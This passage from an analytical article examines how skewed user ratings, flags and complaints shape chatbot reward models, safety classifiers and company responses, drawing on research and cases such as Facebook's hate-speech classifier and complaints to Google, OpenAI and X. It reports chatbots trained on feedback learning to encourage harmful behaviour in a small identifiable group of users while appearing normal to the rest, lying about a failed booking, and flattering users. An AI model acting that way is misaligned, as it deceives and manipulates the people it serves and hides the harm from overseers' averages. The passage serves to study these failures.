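The last column is a real example of skew that depends on content. Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The goodbyes were probably no better than other messages, but they came when users were more likely to react. Training then produced more goodbyes. The model with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing, and both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

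The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals. The team tried to filter these cases out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the problem. They also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

Yet the same reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Such accuracy does not protect against skew, because a reward model that predicted skewed ratings perfectly would also reproduce their skew.

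Nie and colleagues then tested models of five user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether a user continued the conversation, and concluded that none was suitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a useful clarifying question before it, so the models favoured long answers over questions. Thumbs-up also came at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. The models put too much weight on how satisfied the user had seemed before the latest answer.

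The team kept two of the signals, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, to help choose good answers for the training data. Its main reward came from trained annotators, but this left some problems unsolved. One reward model scored the twelfth version of the chatbot above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but users engaged less deeply with the new version in a live test. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

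Meta also limited one form of popularity skew by capping each character's share of the conversations selected for training at 3%. The cap stops a few famous characters from dominating the data, but it doesn't change r₊/r₋. If one character's fans are unusually quick to complain, a smaller sample of their conversations will contain the same proportion of complaints.

### When the chatbot can tell who is rating

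The derivation assumed that a chatbot gives everyone the same answer. But a chatbot can adapt to what users reveal about themselves, so a small group's ratings may mainly affect how it treats that group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

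In one scenario, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Most rated the chatbot higher for sensible advice, but 2% gave higher ratings when it encouraged them to give in. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions of themselves and encouraged them, while behaving normally with the other 98%. Even when every user rewarded bad behaviour, the trained models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

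The remedies were unreliable. Mixing in conventional safety data had little effect in the therapy scenario, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. The team also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In a scenario where a booking tool failed, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about having booked a ticket, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the booking instead.

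Language models played all the users, and the character descriptions made vulnerable users easy to spot. The experiments therefore show what training on ratings can do, but not how often it does so with real people. They suggest that a group can be too small to affect the average rating and still change the answers its own members get. In the same way, an organised group might get answers that suit it, and if those answers harmed outsiders, the company's averages might not reveal it, though Williams and colleagues did not test that case.

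### What happens when people disagree

Most reward models give an answer the same score whoever asked for it, so they combine the views of people who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms those who need the money.

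Suppose that when an answer mentions grants, 80% of users lose one point of benefit and 20% gain 20 points. The average gain is 3.2 points, but 80% of users still prefer an answer that leaves the grants out. Preference comparisons record which answer each user prefers, but not how much the difference matters to them.

Unequal rating rates could produce the same outcome even if most users needed the information. If 60% of users needed it but gave feedback a quarter as often as the others, they would supply only 27% of the comparisons.

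Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward models trained on comparisons rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average share of wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The reward model would rank B first, because B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, even though most people prefer A to B.

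| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B ranks first, although most people prefer A. If the company had never collected comparisons with C, A would have won. So the outcome depends partly on which other answers the company includes.

It also gives people a reason to lie. A's supporters can falsely report that they prefer C to B, which lowers B's average. If about a third of them (slightly more than 20% of all raters) coordinate to do this, A overtakes B even though nobody's preferences have changed.

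Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings work differently because users judge one answer at a time. If everyone is equally likely to rate, the reward model ranks answers by the share of people they satisfy. This ranking also ignores how strongly people feel, so a user who found an answer slightly dull counts as much as one it seriously misled.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that reward models estimate a range of possible scores for each answer, to reveal where people disagree. They tested this on data that combined judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to 25% of these prompts. A version that judged each answer by the low end of its range did so for 13% and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. But the method can detect disagreement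 only among people who gave feedback, so the objections of a group that never rates will not widen the range.

### Can training remove the reward for lying?

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the trained model almost useless to the group by greatly exaggerating a preference on a matter nobody cares about.

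The team proves that with k raters, any strictly strategyproof method, meaning one that never rewards lying, can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or 1% with 100 raters. This follows from a classic result about voting. A rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter, which can ignore what everyone else wants, or always choose between the same two options, which can leave out every good one.

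The team therefore proposes a method that makes lying nearly pointless. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of an answer, such as its length. If five people want lengths of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 words, and the person who wants 140 asks for 10,000 instead, the average rises from 120 to 2,092 but the median stays at 120. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible estimates.

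The amount a rater can gain by lying then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. The gap between the trained model and the best possible one also shrinks as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. But part of that gap is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters, so doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part from growing. This might suit a small team of paid annotators, but chatbot users who leave a rating or two a year could not supply nearly enough data.

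The guarantee also needs assumptions that popularity skew would break. The team assumes that the raters represent the population the model should serve, so if a quiet group is missing from the raters, the median won't reflect its views. The guarantee covers one person acting alone, not a coordinated group, which could control the median if it made up more than half of the raters. The theory also assumes a simple mathematical relationship between an answer's features and each person's preferences.

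Other researchers design training methods that tolerate corrupted feedback, assuming that someone has corrupted only a limited fraction of it. Kleine Buening and colleagues review several of these methods. Some cover only reversed preferences, while others also allow for changes to the training examples themselves. The assumption may not hold for answers with few ratings. In the first example, the answer had 14 ratings from 1,000 users, so ten extra thumbs-down would lower its score from 0.57 to 0.33.

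There is little evidence of how often this happens to chatbots. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, and Williams and colleagues mention deliberate steering as one possible source of bad ratings, but neither documents a coordinated campaign.

Methods that tolerate false ratings would also do little against an organised group whose members are sincere. In the first example, all 24 thumbs-down came from users who disliked the answer. A company that discarded these ratings as suspicious would lose real complaints, but keeping them would leave a score of 0.25 for an answer that satisfied 80% of its users.

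## What does skewed flagging do to a safety classifier?

A safety classifier trained on users' flags learns to predict which outputs people report, and these may not be the harmful ones. If users rarely flag harms to some groups, simple algebra shows that the classifier will tend to miss those harms. But according to AI companies, users' flags play little or no part in training the classifiers that guard chatbots today. Those classifiers do protect some groups better than others, and nobody has fully traced why.

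### When no flag doesn't mean no harm

Suppose a company trains a classifier on its chatbot's outputs, using user flags as labels, and users flag only harmful outputs. The unflagged outputs will include both harmless ones and harmful ones that nobody reported. Researchers call training on such data positive-unlabelled learning, because only some of the positive examples (here, the harmful outputs) have labels.

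If the company treats every unflagged output as harmless, its classifier will in effect predict flags. The score for a given kind of output is:

score = P(harm) × P(flag if harmful)

P(flag if harmful), the flagging chance, is the probability that a harmful output of that kind gets at least one flag. It depends on exposure and the reporting rate. In the invented example of Groups A and B, it was 87% for the famous group and 1% for the obscure one, but a smaller difference is enough to cause problems.

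| Output | P(harm) | Flagging chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably harmful, about a senator | 90% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Probably harmful, about a plumber | 90% | 5% | 0.045 |
| Probably harmless, about a senator | 10% | 50% | 0.05 |

A threshold of 0.3 blocks the probably harmful output about the senator but not the one about the plumber. To block both, the company would have to lower the threshold below 0.045, which would also block every output about senators that has more than a 9% chance of being harmful.

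A flagging chance that is low but equal for everyone does much less damage. If every harmful output has a 5% chance of being flagged, outputs with a 90%, 60% and 10% chance of being harmful score 0.045, 0.03 and 0.005. These scores are in the right order, so the company only has to choose a lower threshold. It can also recover the true probabilities by having staff label a small random sample. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) mentions this approach. If users flag 0.2% of all outputs and staff find that 4% of the sample is harmful, the flagging chance is 5%, and the company can correct every score by dividing it by 0.05.

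Most methods for learning from positive and unlabelled data assume that every positive example is equally likely to be labelled, according to the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018). *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) describes this assumption as unlikely to hold in many situations, and restates it as a requirement that the labelled positives have the same make-up as all the positives. For flags, this means that each group's share of the flagged harms must equal its share of all harms. Popularity skew violates this condition, so a company whose flags are skewed in this way can't rely on the standard methods.

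Other methods let an output's chance of being flagged vary, as long as it depends only on features in the data. The company then has to estimate that chance for each kind of output, and flags alone, like ratings alone, don't contain enough information to do so. These methods also fail if the chance depends on something the data doesn't include, such as whether a screenshot went viral.

The classifier can only learn differences that appear in its input. If the company removed all names, and outputs about senators and plumbers then looked alike and were equally common, the probably harmful ones would all score about 0.25. Removing names would even out scores less for groups that a classifier can recognise from a slur, a dialect or a language.

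Real users also flag harmless outputs, either in mass-reporting campaigns or because they are quicker to flag criticism of their own side. If a campaign got a harmless answer flagged 35% of the time, the classifier would score it 0.35 and block it.

### Reviewing only what scores high

Human review can make the skew worse even if the reviewers never make a mistake. Suppose staff check every output that scores above 0.3, and the company trains the next classifier on their verdicts while still treating unflagged, unchecked outputs as harmless. Staff confirm that 90% of the high-scoring outputs about senators are harmful, so their score rises from 0.45 to 0.9. Nobody checks the outputs about plumbers, so their score stays at 0.045. Outputs about senators now score twenty times as high as those about plumbers, up from ten times. If the company tested the classifier only on the outputs its staff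 had reviewed, it would miss the problem, because none of them would be about plumbers.

Random checks avoid this problem, but they require a lot of reading when harm is rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation classifier. Only 0.017% of a sample of users' prompts contained hateful threats, so staff would need to read nearly 600,000 random prompts to find 100 examples.

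OpenAI therefore chose some texts for labelling at random, some because the current classifier gave them a high score, and some because their score was close to 0.5, which meant the classifier was unsure. About 40% of the texts chosen with this mixture broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen only at random. But a score of 0.045 is neither high nor close to 0.5, so only the random part of the mixture could select the plumber's case.

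### Facebook's "worst of the worst"

The best-documented case of a lopsided classifier comes from Facebook, where users' reports focused on minorities but the classifier did not. The evidence is internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the project, many of them anonymous. The case applies to chatbots only by analogy.

Facebook introduced software to detect hate speech in 2015, and in mid-2019 it began letting the software delete posts without human review. That year, the company said publicly that the software caught more than 80% of hate speech before anyone reported it. An overall figure like that can hide a much lower rate for particular groups.

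In 2019, Facebook researchers working on Project WoW, short for "worst of the worst", showed more than 10,000 users 75 examples of hate speech and asked how harmful each one was. The Washington Post, which obtained documents about the project in 2021, reported that five of the ten posts users rated worst attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. White conservatives the researchers visited in Southern states largely agreed with these ratings.

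Facebook's automated system mostly found different content from what users reported as most harmful. According to a document from April 2020, roughly 90% of the "hate speech" subject to takedown consisted of contempt, disgust or claims of inferiority directed at white people and men, though the period this figure covers is unclear. In 2019, by contrast, 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful attacked Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people or Jews. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, the three derogatory terms that the system removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker" (*Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, by Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020).

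The researchers found several causes. Facebook's rules were "race-blind" and treated insults to white people like insults to any other group. The company had also decided not to let the software delete many slurs automatically, because attacks were hard to distinguish from friendly use within a community. The software also concentrated on mild but very common remarks, such as "men are pigs", at the expense of rarer and more harmful ones.

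Because mild remarks were so common, the 90% figure doesn't show how much worse the software was at protecting minorities. If 75% of rule-breaking posts were aimed at white people and men, software that was three times as likely to catch those posts as the rest would produce that figure. If half were, it would have to be nine times as likely.

In December 2019 the team proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech only when it attacked Black people, Jews, LGBTQ people, Muslims or people of mixed race. Users had rated abuse of these groups the most severe. The software would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could still report other posts for moderators to review. The team hoped to add more groups after retraining the software.

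Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of global public policy, and other leaders rejected most of the plan in February 2020, including its measures for the worst abuse. They thought it protected too few groups and would expose the company to criticism, since it would have ended automatic deletion of comments against women or Mexicans. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might object. The leaders did agree to stop automatically deleting the mildest abuse, contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, which reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day, according to Dwoskin and colleagues.

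Andy Stone, a spokesman for Facebook, by then renamed Meta, said the project had helped show what the company's technology was missing. He said the company had not adopted every part of the project because that would have meant fewer automatic removals of content such as claims that women are inferior and contempt for multiracial people. His point about women fits the documents, but the one about multiracial people is puzzling because the team had wanted to protect them.

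If Facebook had dismissed its users' reports as skewed, it would have missed a good warning that something was wrong. The reports could still have been skewed, because nobody knows what share of all hate speech attacked those four groups. The survey gives the reports some independent support, since participants rated posts they were shown, regardless of who had originally seen them. But it measured how harmful the posts seemed, not how common they were.

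Reports also hurt some of the people they might have protected. Tamela Gordon, who ran a private Facebook group for about 115 Black women, told Dwoskin and colleagues that members were constantly being reported and banned for their posts.

Outsiders had little chance of discovering the imbalance. Laura Murphy, who led an independent civil rights audit of Facebook, said the company had told her it didn't record which groups hateful posts attacked. She learned of the researchers' figures only later. Without records of which groups are attacked, a company can't compare a group's share of flags with its share of takedowns, let alone its share of harms.

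### What today's classifiers learn from

Nobody at Facebook seems to have blamed the imbalance on training with skewed flags. More detail is available about where AI companies' training data come from.

OpenAI's 2022 classifier learned from production data, public datasets and artificial examples. Annotators labelled the production data following detailed instructions, and OpenAI audited their work. The process Markov and colleagues describe doesn't use user flags. The team also masked personal information in the production samples, which would have made it harder for the classifier to learn that certain people's names attract complaints.

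The classifier became biased about groups anyway. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase "all immigrants", 17 were hateful or otherwise broke the rules, and the classifier came to treat the phrase itself as hate. An early version gave the words "black women" a very high hate score. The team added 69,000 artificial examples that paired the same insults with groups of people and with objects such as a "black blanket", so that the score would depend on both the insult and its target. This helped, but text containing the word "gay" could still get a higher hate score. Text about a group that people often attack can therefore trigger too many false alarms, even if no user has flagged anything.

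Newer classifiers depend more on written rules. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic wrote lists of permitted and forbidden content and had a language model generate examples of both. They added harmless examples from contractors rather than from production data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) also used artificial data to train the next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Both versions were built to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, so we can learn little from them about how Anthropic detects attacks on particular people or groups.

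OpenAI's Safety Reasoner reads a written policy and works out whether an output breaks it. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI trained it by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. Older classifiers, including those in OpenAI's public moderation service, infer the policy from thousands of examples that staff have selected, without being given its text.

Written rules could reduce popularity skew. A rule against false accusations of crime protects plumbers as well as senators, even if no plumber has ever complained. But the choice of rules could also be skewed, because the people who write them may think first of harms they have heard about, and a company may add a filter after a well-known person complains.

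The skew could also return when one classifier decides what another will see. To save computing power, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers in some areas to decide what Safety Reasoner will examine, and Anthropic's newer system sends only suspicious exchanges to its second stage. If the first classifier forwards 95% of the harms to senators but 40% of the harms to plumbers, the system will miss at least 60% of the harms to plumbers, however good the second stage is.

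Users' flags may still reach training data through the conversations "flagged for safety review" that Anthropic may train on. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists these separately from what users submit with the thumbs buttons, which hints that automated detectors flag most of them. Classifiers can also affect what later models learn. According to the system card *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI trained the model partly on information from users and used safety classifiers to help filter harmful material from its data. If such a classifier overlooked abuse of one group, more of that abuse could remain in the training data.

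### Do guardrails protect some groups better?

Direct tests of AI classifiers have found gaps between groups, but not always in the groups that popularity skew would predict. *PersonaHate* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, on 7,838 hateful and harmless texts about different groups. Precision is the share of texts labelled hateful that were hateful, and recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier caught. F1 combines the two.

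| Subject of the texts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 94.7% | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Origin | 93.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Disability | 89.4% | 81.2% | 85.1% |
| Gender | 92.4% | 77.3% | 84.2% |
| Race | 87.7% | 79.5% | 83.4% |
| Sexuality | 84.4% | 73.0% | 78.3% |

The gaps were wider within these categories. F1 was highest for texts about Christians (92.8%) and lowest for texts about straight people (63.5%). Straight people are not an obscure group, but there may be few examples of hate speech against them for a classifier to learn from.

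Missing flags lower a group's scores, so the classifier should miss more harm to that group but also raise fewer false alarms about it. Llama Guard's results for sexuality don't fit this pattern, because both precision and recall were the lowest of any category. The comparison isn't conclusive, since precision also depends on how many of the test texts were hateful, and a shortage of examples could lower both precision and recall.

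False alarms were a much bigger problem in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026). Perspective, a widely used tool for scoring comments, correctly identified 87 hateful texts about gay people but also labelled 508 harmless ones as hateful. All but one of the detectors did badly on texts about gay people. One harmless text they got wrong began "Gay people are awesome". These errors look much more like OpenAI's trouble with "all immigrants" than like the effect of too few flags.

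Some gaps in error rates between groups come partly from the tests used to measure them. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that the language model GLM wrongly labelled 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. In matching sentences that differed only in the group, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of GLM's 13 errors about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, and the test had no equivalent for some other groups. Facebook had cited the difficulty of handling reclaimed slurs when it decided not to delete many slurs automatically.

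The finding closest to popularity skew comes from *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how language models respond to harmful and harmless prompts. Models often protected prominent racial and religious groups better than disabled people, and were also too cautious about harmless prompts that mentioned prominent groups. This pattern could arise if well-known groups attracted most of the complaints, or if they appeared more often in the training text or in the developers' own safety tests. Llama Guard did slightly better on disability than on race, so the disadvantage isn't universal.

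Differences between languages can be larger. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested three classifiers on implicit hate, which attacks a group without obvious slurs. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard missed between 9% and 24% of it in nine languages, but 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. All three classifiers missed the most hate and raised the fewest false alarms in this form of Hindi. The simpler explanation seems to be that they could barely process it, though missing flags should leave the same pattern.

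Models from different developers also share some weaknesses. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested how well general-purpose models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families detect hate speech. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, scores for the best- and worst-protected groups differed by 0.12. The differences between groups were systematic and did not depend on one particular model. Google and Alibaba have different users, so a shared pattern is more likely to come from text or labels that both companies' models learned from than from either company's flags.

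Annotators may also introduce skew. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, trained separate classifiers on comments labelled by men and by women to study how each group's idea of what is offensive carries over into the classifier. If annotators overlook an insult that only its targets would recognise, the classifier can learn to overlook it too, whatever users report.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that it caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

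Reporting could have contributed here, because OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on past cases with help from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A case exists only if a person or system has discovered the abuse. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) argues that victims' reports are a highly biased source of training data, because they come only from children who are mature enough to see the value of reporting and are not under an offender's control. That argument concerns age and manipulation, not race, and OpenAI's data may not have come from victims' reports. Rodriguez and colleagues do not identify a cause and want OpenAI to investigate. The 61.3% applies only to abuse that had already been discovered, and the classifier could do better or worse on images from undiscovered cases.

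## Whose complaints get an AI system changed?

A complaint can change an AI system without becoming training data. A company that takes a complaint seriously may block a name, withdraw a model or tighten a rule within hours. Evidence on whose complaints have this effect comes mostly from publicised cases at AI companies. The one controlled comparison tested how X handled reports about AI-generated images, so it applies to AI companies only by analogy.

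Publicised cases show that prominent people sometimes get results, but not how often, because fame helps a case reach the news. As an invented example, suppose famous people send a company 1,000 complaints, everyone else sends 100,000, and the company acts on 10% from each group. Journalists report half of the 100 successful complaints from famous people and one in 1,000 of the 10,000 from everyone else. Readers hear about 50 famous people and 10 unknown ones, and may conclude that the company listens mainly to celebrities, although it acted on complaints from both groups at the same rate.

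### A senator, an estate and an actor

In 2025, when asked whether US senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape, Google's Gemma model invented a story that a state trooper had accused her during her 1987 election campaign. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn's office pointed out that the campaign took place in 1998 and that Gemma's links led to error pages and unrelated articles. Hours after she published the letter, Google announced that it was withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*.

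Google's announcement said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, which it was never meant to answer. The announcement didn't address the letter directly, as Android Authority noted, but the timing strongly suggests that the letter played a part. Developers could still use the model in their own software, according to Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator*.

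Before writing, Blackburn had also questioned a Google representative about Gemma's false claims at a Senate committee hearing, an opportunity few people have. Even so, she got only part of what she wanted. On 21 November, her office complained in the press release *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) that Google had still not responded meaningfully.

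OpenAI faced complaints about Sora, an app that makes realistic videos. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) describes fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police. The videos spread widely on social media. King's estate complained. On 16 October, about three weeks after the app launched, the estate and OpenAI jointly announced a pause on the use of his likeness, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025).

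Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, had asked the public to stop sending her AI videos of him, and Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice had echoed her. Michigan Public reports a block on videos of King but mentions none for Williams. Both men are famous, so the difference may come from where the complaints went. King's estate complained to OpenAI, whereas Zelda Williams appealed to the people making the videos. An estate can also have legal rights to enforce, since in California a public figure's heirs own the rights to that person's likeness for 70 years. Williams's family may also have approached OpenAI privately, so the comparison is only suggestive.

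The actor Bryan Cranston went to his union, SAG-AFTRA, after users generated videos of him even though OpenAI's policy already required living people to opt in before others could use their likeness. On 20 October the union issued a joint statement with Cranston, OpenAI, two talent agencies and the agents' trade association. In it, OpenAI "expressed regret" and said it had strengthened its controls (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Sean Astin, the union's president, praised Cranston for going to his union and his professional representatives, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

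### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of sons he has. His formal complaint, which the privacy group noyb (2025) filed with Norway's data protection authority, describes him as a "regular person" who has never been in the public eye. Holmen had first complained to OpenAI himself and received what the filing calls a "template-answer".

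ChatGPT stopped repeating the story, but apparently not because of him. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) explains that OpenAI had since updated ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks about a person. The original conversation remained, and noyb feared that the false information might also remain inside the model. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. The authority does not appear to have published a decision.

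His case differs from Blackburn's in more than fame. She complained about a product that Google could withdraw, while he complained about something a model had made up. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out that the reasons it did so are still unclear. A public figure had fared little better with an April 2024 noyb complaint about a wrong date of birth. OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block it in response to certain prompts.

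### Names that ChatGPT would not say

Some people got their names blocked in ChatGPT, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever it tried to write "David Mayer". The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that OpenAI fixed this within days, but that several other names still triggered an error. Two of these belonged to the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Mind Matters adds Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority.

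People who know the law well may be better at getting such a block, but that is a guess. OpenAI said only that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. That the people affected requested this is speculation. The environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, the most famous candidate for "David Mayer", denied asking for anything, according to ZME Science. OpenAI called the block on that name a mistake by one of its tools.

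Suing OpenAI did not guarantee that ChatGPT would block a person's name either. Mark Walters sued the company for defamation in 2023, but ChatGPT still wrote about him in a later test, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. He may not have wanted a block, since it would also have removed accurate information about him.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI restored GPT-4o after many ordinary users protested its removal. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT without notice, including GPT-4o, whose flattering update it had withdrawn in April. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Willison, 2025). He said that OpenAI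 would watch usage to decide how long to keep the model. Four days later, all paying users had it back.

The harm here was the loss of a tool or a companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts about the change and found that about 13% described relying on the model for practical purposes such as work. One user called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business".

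The protesters then organised under the name Keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted 57,419 of the movement's posts by theme and found that 11% were about collective action and 10% about users' rights and the governance of AI. But when OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, a second protest failed to save the model. The second campaign was better organised than the first, so organisation alone can't explain why the first succeeded.

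One difference is that OpenAI now had usage figures to weigh against the complaints. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. Counting users is a sensible check on a loud minority, but this figure probably understates the model's popularity. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so most of the people counted could not have chosen it. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. OpenAI also said that newer models had become good enough to replace GPT-4o.

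### Grok after the restrictions

The complaints about Grok, the chatbot built into X, concerned much more serious harm. In December 2025 its developer, xAI, introduced image editing, and users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs and post the results publicly. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) cites an estimate of 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. Bloomberg reported on the problem on 7 January 2026. Two days later X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced technical restrictions on editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

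These measures did not end the abuse. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) sampled public conversations with Grok roughly at random between 19 February and 27 March. They could analyse 50,041 conversations in which Grok had produced an image. In 1,526 of these, or about 3%, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of those 1,526, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. They have no comparable data from before January, so they can't tell whether the restrictions reduced the rate.

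The targets ranged widely in fame. The team's AI model classed 25% of them as content creators, 24% as celebrities and 23% as private individuals. These shares are rough, because the model's labels matched those of human annotators only 52% of the time in a check of 200 targets, and it often confused private individuals with content creators. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that 56% of the targets of AI-generated sexual images on the forum 4chan were not celebrities.

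Celebrities were often targeted. The singer Billie Eilish and the actor Sydney Sweeney each appeared in 28 of the conversations, more than anyone else the model could identify. Elon Musk, who owns both X and xAI, was also among the most frequent targets. Fontana and colleagues did not examine who had complained, so their data can't show whether X responded faster to celebrities. The January measures followed reporting about the problem as a whole, and no single complainant seems to have prompted them.

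### Two ways to report the same picture

X had been slow to act on intimate images before Grok could make them. In the one controlled comparison, Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, 2024) used AI to create nude pictures of five fictional women, posted 50 copies from ten new accounts, and reported them while posing as the women. They filed half of the reports through X's form for non-consensual nudity and half through its form for copyright infringement. The messages were as similar as the forms allowed, and both demanded immediate removal, but one began "This is a photo of me" and the other "I own the copyright to this photo".

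| | Copyright form | Nudity form |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20 hours | – |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Fame and press coverage can't explain the difference, because the women didn't exist and each post averaged only about eight views. Severity can't explain it either, because the pictures were the same. Chance is also unlikely. X removed all the pictures of the same woman that were reported for copyright within minutes of each other, so the 25 reports may represent only five decisions. But if the form made no difference and five of ten decisions were removals, all five would be copyright reports only once in 252 times.

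The most likely explanation is legal force. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice. At the time, no federal law required them to remove intimate images posted without consent. X prohibited such images and promised to permanently suspend anyone who posted them, but nobody outside X could enforce that policy.

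The forms differed in other ways too. The copyright message needed additional legal statements, because a short version had failed in a trial run. The nudity form asked for official identification, which might have put fictional women at a disadvantage, although X never said anything was missing. The test also covered only one platform and used only pictures of young white women.

Above all, Li and colleagues included no famous complainants in their study. Their results show that someone who isn't famous can succeed with the right legal claim, but they don't show whether a film star's report through the nudity form would have fared better. Many victims can't make a copyright claim, because the copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. Making a claim is also alarming for someone reporting an abuser, because X passes the complainant's name and address to the person who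 posted the picture.

### Is it fame or something else?

The publicised cases differ in many ways besides the complainant's fame, so other explanations may fit them better.

| Complaint | Harm | Legal basis | What a fix required | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
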